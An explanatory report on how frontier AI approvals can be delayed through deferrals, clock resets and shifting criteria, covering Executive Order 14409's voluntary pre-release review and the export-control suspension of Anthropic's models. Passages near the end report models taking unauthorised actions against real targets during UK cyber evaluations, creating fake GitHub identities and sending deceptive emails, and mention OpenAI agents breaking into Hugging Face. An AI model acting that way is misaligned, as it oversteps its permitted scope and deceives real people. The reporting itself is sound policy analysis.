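# Deferrals and shifting evaluation criteria in the licensing of frontier AI systems

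## How an approval can be delayed without a refusal

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose model that can write, program and analyse across many subjects, and that matches or exceeds the best existing models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind lead the field, followed by several other American and Chinese companies. The Center for American Progress (2026), an advocacy think tank, notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the term is a moving benchmark. A model belongs to the frontier only by comparison with its rivals, so it can lose that status without changing if they improve.

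A licence is permission that a public authority must give before anyone may release or use a system. Drugs and aircraft have needed one for decades. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes treating frontier AI roughly as the United States treats new aircraft designs, calls the general scheme approval regulation. Under it, a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. Part of the case for such a scheme is that developers know things about their models that governments do not, and that a failure could harm whole populations while the developer keeps most of the gains. Licensing can also be de facto, meaning that developers wait for official consent although no law requires it. The Center for American Progress applies this term to the US review of models under Executive Order 14409.

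A licensing authority can keep an AI system off the market by refusing it or by not finishing the review. If the review is unfinished, the developer may have no stated reasons to dispute.

### The steps of a licensing procedure

Most procedures have five steps: application, a check for completeness, testing, decision and appeal. The developer files a description of the system and its safeguards, along with its own test results. Officials then check that the file contains everything required, without yet judging whether it is convincing. This check can delay a decision because the review clock (the time limit for a decision, with rules on when it starts, pauses and ends) often starts only when officials accept the file as complete.

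The evaluator is the body that tests the system and reports whether it meets the criteria. It may or may not be the authority that decides on approval. In the European Union, for example, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates new medicines and makes recommendations, but the European Commission grants the authorisation.

EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes the timetable for such a review. The agency's committee must adopt its opinion within 210 "active" days. Two members lead separate assessments of the evidence, other members criticise both, and by day 120 the committee sends the company a list of questions. The clock pauses, usually for three months, while the company answers. By day 180 the committee has usually drawn up a shorter list of unresolved issues, and the clock pauses again, usually for one month. With the pauses, the whole assessment takes about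 a year.

*Certified Safe* would start the approval process much earlier for AI. A developer planning to train a model above some threshold of computing power would first need an authorisation to train it. During training, the regulator would list the requirements the model must meet before release, and the developer would plan an experiment for each. The experiments would take place after training, followed by a finding of compliance and then a document setting the terms of legal use. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also distinguished a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it, and favoured having both because thieves can take a model before its release and companies use their models internally long before the public does. A slow decision on a development licence delays the creation of the model, not just the release of a finished one.

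### Deferral, shifting criteria and tailored standards

Deferral means putting off a decision without approving or refusing. The honest reason to defer is that evidence is missing, which Carpenter and Ting (2007) model mathematically in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. In their model, nobody knows a product's true quality. Prior knowledge is equivalent to *n* past trials with *a* successes, so expected quality is *a*/*n*. If *n′* further tests bring *a′* successes, the estimate becomes (*a* + *a′*)/(*n* + *n′*). The regulator gains from approving only if expected quality exceeds its standard, *k*.

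Suppose, for illustration, that a product has succeeded in 3 of 7 tests and that approval requires an expected quality of 0.44. Its expected quality is 3/7, or about 0.43, so a regulator deciding today would refuse. One more success would raise the estimate to 4/8, or 0.50, and the product would pass. A failure would lower it to 3/8, further below the standard. Waiting for that test has value because its result could change the decision. If no possible result could do so, the regulator would need some other reason to wait.

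Carpenter and Ting also describe an earlier model by Carpenter in which a regulator watches evidence arrive over time. Good products may wait, but the regulator eventually accepts all of them. Eventual approval is worth more to a drug that will still be useful in ten years than to a product with a short life.

Shifting criteria are changes, made after review has begun, to what the evaluator measures, how it scores the result or what result is enough. The usual justification is a newly found hazard. *Certified Safe* points to emergent capabilities, which appear in a model abruptly instead of growing in step with its size. An evaluator that finds one halfway through a review has good reason to add a test for it. Criteria also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives the example of early rules that selected models by the computing power spent on pre-training, the first and broadest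 phase of training. Reinforcement learning after pre-training, and the computing power a model uses while it answers, have since grown in importance, so a threshold on pre-training alone can miss what matters. The paper concludes that any threshold written into rules must be open to change.

A new threshold need not apply to an application already under review. An authority could apply it only to later applications, which would be fair to the current applicant, but if the hazard is real, the system under review may well pose it. Changes in criteria can also help applicants. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2014) cites a proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to lower the requirements for Alzheimer's drugs. Subtle gains on tests of memory and reasoning would be enough, and researchers would no longer have to show that patients coped better with daily life.

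A tailored standard is a requirement that an authority sets for one applicant or system but not for comparable ones. The authority can defend it by arguing that nothing comparable exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that a model trained on unusual data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general tests. A general test would miss that danger. The line-by-line requirements in *Certified Safe* are deliberately specific to each model, and they are written before the final experiments begin, so the developer knows what it has to prove. A requirement with identical wording gives no such warning if the authority adds it after the results are in.

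Because there are so few frontier developers, it is hard to tell whether a special requirement is justified or unfair. A drug regulator that treats one blood-pressure pill differently can explain why by comparing it with dozens of others. An AI authority may have only two or three models to compare, all designed differently, so it can nearly always name some way in which the model under review is new.

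### A 195-day review under a 90-day limit

A clock stop is a pause in the review clock. EMA's *Clock stop* defines it for medicines as the period when evaluation officially halts while the applicant prepares its answers; the clock resumes when the answers arrive. A clock reset returns the clock to zero, usually after a new submission or a new requirement. The difference in delay between the two can be large.

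Suppose a law gives an authority 90 days to decide on an AI model. On day 60, the evaluator asks the developer how the model behaves when it controls other software, which pauses the 90-day period. The developer needs 45 days to run the tests and reply. After reading the reply, the authority concludes that its existing metric misses something and adopts a new one, which restarts the 90-day period under the rules. The authority then decides on the last permitted day.

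| Event | Days since the start | Reading of the review clock |
|---|---|---|
| Authority accepts the file as complete | 0 | 0 |
| Question to the developer; clock stops | 60 | 60 |
| Answer and new metric; clock resets | 105 | 0 |
| Decision | 195 | 90 |

The total is 60 + 45 + 90 = 195 days, and the authority has not missed a deadline. It would count this review as on time in its annual statistics.

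With the stop alone, the clock would have resumed at 60 and the decision would have come by day 135. The reset added the other 60 days, which was the time the evaluator had already used. In general, a review with a limit of *L* days and a stop of *s* days lasts at most *L* + *s* days, and a reset when the clock reads *u* raises that maximum to *L* + *s* + *u*. The later the reset, the more time it adds, and if the rules don't cap the number of resets, a review has no maximum length.

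The delay in the example doesn't require bad faith. The question was sensible, the developer needed the 45 days to run the tests, and the new metric may be better than the old one. Applicants also lengthen real reviews. In 2022, clock stops lasted longer on average than the assessment of the medicines, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*. The EMA complained that companies kept asking for longer clock stops, and it now wants them to justify each extension.

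How much a 195-day review matters for a frontier model depends on how fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, rates language models on an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, and counted how long each top-rated model kept its lead. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led for 352 days. Seventeen other models led between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. The review in the example would last about four times as long as the median lead and about twice as long as o1's. Even a review that took exactly the 90 days allowed would last nearly twice as long as the median lead.

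These figures track which model has the top score, and a model still has value after losing that position. Epoch AI counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one well inside the margin of error. GPT-5's 61-day lead ended when GPT-5 Pro, also from OpenAI, scored 150.48 points against 150.00, which hardly hurt the company. Still, a developer whose model waits 195 days will probably release it after the lead has changed several times, and users will have gone without any improvements it offered in the meantime.

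### Approving a dangerous system, holding back a safe one

An evaluator can err by approving a dangerous system or by holding back a safe one. Carpenter and Ting call the approval of a bad product a "Type I" error and the rejection or delay of a good one a "Type II" error, while Viscusi and Zeckhauser reverse the labels. Counting delay as an error is important because an authority that never refuses a safe system can still do harm by approving it late.

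A bad approval is usually a more visible mistake than a delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, by critics of the agency, argues that people injured by an approved drug can be identified and have doctors and lawyers. Their injuries lead to the drug's withdrawal, so the mistake tends to get corrected. People who die for want of a drug still under review mostly never learn that it would have helped them, and there are no injuries to force the agency to reconsider.

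Two drug cases in Carpenter and Ting show that deaths from a delayed approval are harder to count than deaths from an approved drug. Merck withdrew its arthritis drug Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found twice the rate of strokes and heart attacks in patients taking it, and a disputed memorandum by an FDA epidemiologist attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to its use. A critic of the FDA estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a heart drug, caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting caution that this estimate had no rigorous statistical method behind it, and they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted it. The deaths may have been real, but counting them means estimating how many patients would have lived if the agency had approved the drug sooner, which is much harder than comparing two groups in a trial.

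People blame regulators more for harms they can see. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that regulators behave as if a life taken by a drug counts for much more than a life saved by it. If it counted three times as much, a regulator would reject a drug that saved two people for each one it killed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser also say that, between risks of equal expected size, a regulator should prefer the uncertain one, because experience will show whether to continue. This advice assumes that the regulator can stop the activity. A regulator can order a pill off the shelves, but nobody can recall an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once others have copied them. The advice is stronger for a model that stays on its developer's servers.

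Outside pressure can also speed up a review. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 empirical studies and found limited evidence that outside pressure affects review times. In one of the studies, wealthy patient groups and press coverage were associated with faster reviews, which suggests that delay becomes politically harder once enough people are watching. Frontier developers are rich and well known, and can publicize a delay themselves, but the people who might have used the model are no easier to identify than the patients who might have used a delayed drug.

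### Five questions about any review

The scope for delay in a licensing procedure depends on when the review period starts, what pauses it, what happens when it expires, who may change the criteria, and who reviews the evaluator.

It can be unclear when a review period starts. Some deadlines in EU medicines law run from the "receipt" of a document, a word the law does not clearly define. In *Information on clock-stops/restarts for processes implemented in IRIS*, a presentation for EMA, Penaranda (2025) reported that some of the agency's procedures had started the clock when the agency sent the electronic package and others when the recipient opened it. That difference is a few days, but whether informal testing before the application counts toward the review period can make a difference of months.

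It matters who may pause an evaluation, for what reason, how often and for how long. The European Medicines Agency's procedure has one or two pauses, and the committee must agree to their length.

When the time limit for a decision expires, the law may treat the authority's silence as approval, a rule known as deemed approval. It may instead let the applicant go to court, or it may provide for nothing, which makes the limit closer to a target. Deemed approval puts pressure on the authority, which must either refuse or let the system through even if it still lacks evidence on the last day. The US drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress extended the period to 180 days after the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused birth defects.

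The power to change criteria may lie with a legislature, with the authority after public consultation, or with the evaluator alone. It also matters whether outsiders can see the criteria. Forrest and colleagues note that where the FDA has no explicit criteria, undue influence is hard to tell from legitimate discretion. If the criteria are secret, an applicant may be unable to show that they have changed.

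A company that disagrees with EMA's opinion has 15 days to ask for a re-examination. Two different committee members then lead the work for up to 60 active days, and they consider only the points the company raises and the data the committee already had. The company can ask for a re-examination only after the committee has adopted an opinion, so it cannot use the procedure while the clock is stopped.

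## The US review of frontier models before release

No federal law requires developers to get permission before releasing an AI model in the United States. But in 2026 the White House got Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold powerful models from customers they wanted to serve. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary review of such models.

The government was already testing new models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and was renamed under Trump, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By early May it had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The blogger Zvi wrote in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that these tests had not yet had consequences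 for any model or noticeably slowed releases. He wondered whether it would soon be possible for a model to fail one.

### The refusal to widen access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding software flaws that hackers could use it for attacks. It gave a limited number of companies access through Project Glasswing. According to Zvi, Anthropic then wanted to admit more companies and the White House said no. Zvi doubted that the White House had the legal authority to block this, but Anthropic accepted the decision.

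Giving fewer users access to the model leaves attackers fewer routes to it, but more organisations must then defend their software without it. These included European firms, for which the European Union was seeking access. The policy commentator Neil Chilson, whom Zvi cites, thought that this refusal did little harm but worried about the precedent, because informal decisions favour well-connected companies and can be worse than formal regulation. There was no public application, criterion or date for another decision, so outsiders could not tell whether the White House had refused the wider release or deferred it.

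### From 90 days to 30

By May the White House had drafted an executive order on pre-release review. The seven-page draft circulated among officials and selected companies before Politico published it on 22 May, according to PPC Land (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that developers would have been able to submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the period as "at least" 90 days, which would make 90 days the minimum time the government had with a model before release rather than the maximum.

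Trump was to sign the order on 21 May. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Seddiq (2026) reported in *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* that Trump said he disliked parts of the text and thought it "could have been a blocker". Trump also told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

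SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks opposed the order and OpenAI supported it. A source for Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) raised a concern other than lost time, that a company sharing a model with US agencies for 90 days might be unable to share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

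Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a version of the order with a 30-day limit. Its main sponsors, according to Claims Journal (2026), were Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. Thirty days, unlike 90, is shorter than the roughly seven weeks that a top-rated model typically keeps its lead. But the 30-day period does not run up to the public release.

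### Section 3, clause by clause

The Federal Register printed the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of AI models and design a voluntary framework for reviewing them.

Under section 3(a), the test measures "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that reaches a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. Keeping the test of hacking ability secret could make it harder for adversaries to learn what the government considers dangerous and for developers to train their models to score just below the threshold.

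The secrecy makes it hard for developers to detect changes to the test. Officials must "maintain" the test as well as develop it, so they can revise it. The order does not require them to announce revisions or to exempt models already under review, and they share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". If a developer's new model is covered when its previous one was not, the developer may be unable to tell whether the new model is more capable or the NSA has lowered the threshold.

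Section 3(b) describes the framework, which officials must design with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered, but the order sets no deadline for the answer. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also jointly select "trusted partners", organisations that may use the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

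The procedure's only time limit is on the government's access, which may last up to 30 days before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government is also a trusted partner. The 30 days therefore end when the remaining partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. Press reports often omitted this distinction. Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), for example, described a review of up to 30 days before public release.

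Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March and plans to release it to partners on 31 March, which gives the government its full 30 days. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' phase can last, so if it lasts until 31 May, the public gets the model 91 days after the government did. Readers of the reports on the May draft would have expected about the same wait from a 90-day review.

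The 30 days are counted back from the developer's planned release date, not forward from the acceptance of an application. The order has no rule on whether a question from the evaluator pauses the period or a new version of the model restarts it. If officials ask for another safeguard and the developer postpones the release to build it, the 30 days before the new date could count as a new period. The developer receives neither an approval nor a refusal when the period ends.

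Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so on paper a release needs neither a licence nor preclearance. But this disclaimer covers only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline.

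The order provides no appeal and no outside check on the evaluators. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could object that they had exceeded the 30-day limit, but it could not sue on that ground. It would have to show that they had broken some other law.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

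OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 in June, while officials were still working on the test and the framework. A source told Axios that the company had been discussing the release with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and said companies should expect the same for any similarly capable model.

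OpenAI released the model to about 20 customers on 26 June, without naming them. Accounts differ on who chose them. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the government would be approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, in an announcement quoted by the Center for American Progress. Altman's public comments are closer to what he told staff. He wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. The order has the two sides select partners together, so a government veto over each customer would go beyond its text.

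OpenAI said that the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged, as Gorge News Center reported, that combining the model with other tools might create unforeseen risks, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The phased release therefore looks partly like OpenAI's choice, though Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch.

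During the preview, CAISI did more testing, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source confirmed that the administration had given the company the go-ahead, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported this by the next day. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. As far as outsiders can tell, the whole delay fell in the partners' phase, for which the order sets no time limit.

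Thirteen days is a short wait, but the criteria are harder to judge. Altman gave no details of the "many changes" he said OpenAI had made during its talks with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The changes may well have made the model safer, but they may also have met demands that arose only during the talks. The classified test was not due until 1 August and the government had published no interim criteria, so there is nothing to compare the final requirements with.

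### An unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the framework by the deadline, and the next day it went through the text with a group of companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. The White House did not release the framework to the public. The order classifies the test but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to read. An official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*) that the administration would not necessarily broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

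Much of what the public knows about the contents comes from people who spoke to Axios for an August *Scoop*. They said a covered frontier model has to be closed-source (its developer does not release the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. Neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. The first, like the word "frontier", depends on what rivals have released. The second could include biological weapons, for example, so it sounds broader than the order's threshold, which depends only on cyber capabilities.

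Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Evaluators have good reason to want this, since an early version may lack the safeguards and abilities of the final one. But reviewing a nearly finished model mostly delays its release, whereas a review of an earlier version could run alongside the developer's remaining work.

During the 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If she is right, a review would interrupt the company's internal use of the model as well as delay its launch. One safety argument for interrupting internal use is that a model can be dangerous before release. An unreleased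 model played a part when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and postponing only the public launch would not address that kind of danger.

No single office is in charge of the review. Axios reported that officials from various parts of the administration would conduct it, which brings in more expertise but leaves it unclear who can declare a review finished. The GPT-5.6 talks had already involved two White House offices as well as the Commerce Department and the Treasury. By September, friction had developed between the Commerce Department and the White House technology office, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). A developer may therefore satisfy one office and still have to wait for another.

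The administration also reviewed OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Before the 1 August deadline, Semafor reported that Altman was going to Washington to brief officials on the company's latest advanced model. In early September, when Astra was close to release, he confirmed that the review had taken place. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability. Altman called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, adding "But we of course did it." His interview, in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), gives no dates or length for the review. The order doesn't require the government or the developer to disclose these details, or even to confirm that a review happened. The public record therefore depends on what executives and anonymous sources choose to mention.

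The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions*. Nobody outside the process knew for certain which models it covered or whether a company could share a model with foreign governments. The question about foreign governments had come up in May, over the 90-day draft, and still had no public answer. On 3 December, administration officials met six companies to set dates for carrying out the White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement. The dates reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern the companies' own controls, auditors and board committees, and none limits the length of a government review.

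### Voluntary review or licensing

The White House denies that it licenses AI models. When news of the green light for GPT-5.6 came out, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", and that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the disclaimer in section 3(c) and said all testing and meetings were voluntary. The official was right about the law. OpenAI broke no rule by talking to the government, and launching on 26 June would not have violated the order.

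The Center for American Progress replies that the administration already acts as a licensing authority, setting the standards a model must meet and deciding who may use it early and when the public gets it, all without statutory authority. The Center argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though no single step does. It regards the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. The label also has support on the right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Nolan quotes, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy.

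The release of GPT-5.6 fits the definition of de facto licensing if the term means that developers wait for official consent that no law requires. According to Smillie, OpenAI said that it had received a green light from government leadership. Altman had also written that the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could, which implies that OpenAI did not control its own timing.

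The Center's explanation of why OpenAI complied is less certain. The Center infers that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since the Commerce Department had acted only two weeks before the limited release. But OpenAI was already cooperating before then, and Anthropic had accepted the refusal over Mythos Preview before any export controls existed. Companies may simply want good relations with a government that can hurt them in many ways and is a large customer. It will remain unclear how voluntary the review is until a leading developer declines it.

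The Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It worries that a president could secretly use such a power to hold back one company's model while allowing one from a competitor in which his family had invested, or to give his own party early access before an election. The Center presents both cases as hypothetical. As safeguards, it proposes mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a congressional override.

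OpenAI's position lies between the two. The day after Trump signed the order, OpenAI proposed that CAISI assess the most capable models before release but have no authority to approve or block them. It also argued that a shortage of government staff or an administrative bottleneck should not delay a launch, according to longform.social's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance*. Three weeks later, it accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6 as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it would keep useful tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and international partners.

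Altman's tone became warmer with experience. In July he approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and predicted that the next review would be smoother because OpenAI now understood the process. In September he said that close engagement with the safety institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important. His July prediction may well have been right, but it also shows how much a company gains from having been through the process before, since the procedure is unpublished and newcomers cannot study it in advance.

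### Smaller and open-model developers

The companies at the White House on 4 August included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Companies that were not invited did not learn what was in the framework, and Axios reported that it would probably not cover many companies with less advanced systems. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that by September a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published, and notes that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

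The framework excludes open models, so their developers can skip the 30 days that closed competitors must wait. Nolan reports that some observers see this as a benefit for companies trying to catch up with the leaders. But some developers of open models fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Nolan gives no figures to show that customers have moved. Still, a hospital or bank choosing between two models might reasonably prefer the one that the government has tested, even if the test was never meant as an endorsement.

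The exclusion is odd from a security point of view. It leaves out the open models of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese companies whose releases, Nolan writes, worry Washington most. Those companies probably would not have volunteered for a US review anyway. Leaving out American open models is more serious. Developers cannot recall an open model after release, so if a review before release is useful for any model, it ought to be useful for an open one.

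Some critics accept the review but object to where in government it takes place. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that there was "No law. No process. No oversight." She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, and argues that a civilian agency is easier to question than the national security apparatus. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public and argued that it cannot work if only the technology companies know what is in it.

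The government could publish the framework while keeping the test's questions and pass mark classified. A smaller developer could then learn how to apply, how long the government may keep a model, and what happens to the model in the meantime.

### Whether 30 days is enough

Most complaints about the review concern its burden on developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, also warns that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks. It does not say how long the review should be, which probably depends on the risk. An evaluator can run a fixed set of hacking exercises quickly, but needs longer to find out what a model does when it works for days with other software.

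The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity evaluations in July. Sol, which had just passed through the American review, accounted for two of them. The models had created fake identities on the software platform GitHub and sent deceptive emails. Nolan writes that researchers still did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

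The American evaluators did not necessarily miss anything. The British institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards, so it was not testing the product the public received. CAISI may also have seen similar behaviour and judged the safeguards sufficient, but its results are not public. The British findings suggest that some risks appear only under particular conditions, and a short review leaves less time to test those conditions.

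Because participation is voluntary, a longer limit would give developers more reason to decline, and a model that skips the review gets no testing under the framework. The partners' phase partly addresses this problem, because evaluators can continue their work while a small group uses the model, as CAISI did with GPT-5.6. The extra time was 13 days, but under the order it could have been 13 weeks, and OpenAI would have had no deadline to invoke.

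## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reports thousands of hours of testing in total.

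At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model inside or outside the United States. A legal overview on Mondaq says the company had 90 minutes to comply. By midnight it had switched off both models for all users worldwide, according to the R Street Institute.

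The letter did not require a worldwide shutdown, since American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have gone on using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, so it could be sure of excluding foreigners only if it suspended access for everyone.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, which MeriTalk describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. The product had been available for three days when the controls began.

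### A licence requirement by private letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to particular customers in China, often before issuing a public rule. The article calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

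Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the letter applied equally to Canadians, which a defender could justify by arguing that a hostile agency can open an account through a friendly country. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

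It is also unclear whether using an AI model counts as an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive only replies to their prompts, not the model's weights or code. The Harvard analysis notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. It predicts Commerce will reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic itself has often complained about.

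*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal authority plausible and offers a narrower theory under which individual answers might be controlled technology if they help someone build cyberattack tools. That theory would support a ban on those answers, but to ban all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were failing to block such answers. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law went that far.

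Restricting access by nationality also did little to address the danger. An American criminal could have exploited a gap in Fable's safeguards as easily as a foreign one, and if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, Americans would have kept access to the model with the gap still open. The rule was based on nationality because Commerce was using a power over exports. Mondaq reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data, so a second letter might cut off only foreigners.

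### The 90-day clock for an export licence

Anthropic could have applied for a licence. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, a reposted trade-press article, says that the letter directed the company to the bureau's online portal and that the requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Although the requirement was open-ended, Executive Order 12981, as printed in the Federal Register (1995), requires officials to decide every export licence application, or refer it to the President, within 90 days of registering it.

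The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 750*, the regulation that implements this, divides the time among the agencies. If they disagree at every stage, the steps add up to exactly 90 days.

| Step | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to other agencies | 9 | 9 |
| Agencies recommend approval or denial | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee settles any disagreement | 14 | 53 |
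| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 58 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A dissenting agency may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

The clock starts when BIS enters the application in its system, which it must do "promptly", not when the applicant sends it. Delays the applicant agrees to, requests for more information, checks on the recipient and consultations with foreign governments all stop the clock. BIS can also return an application whose defects it cannot correct. If the applicant files again, BIS treats the application as new and the clock restarts.

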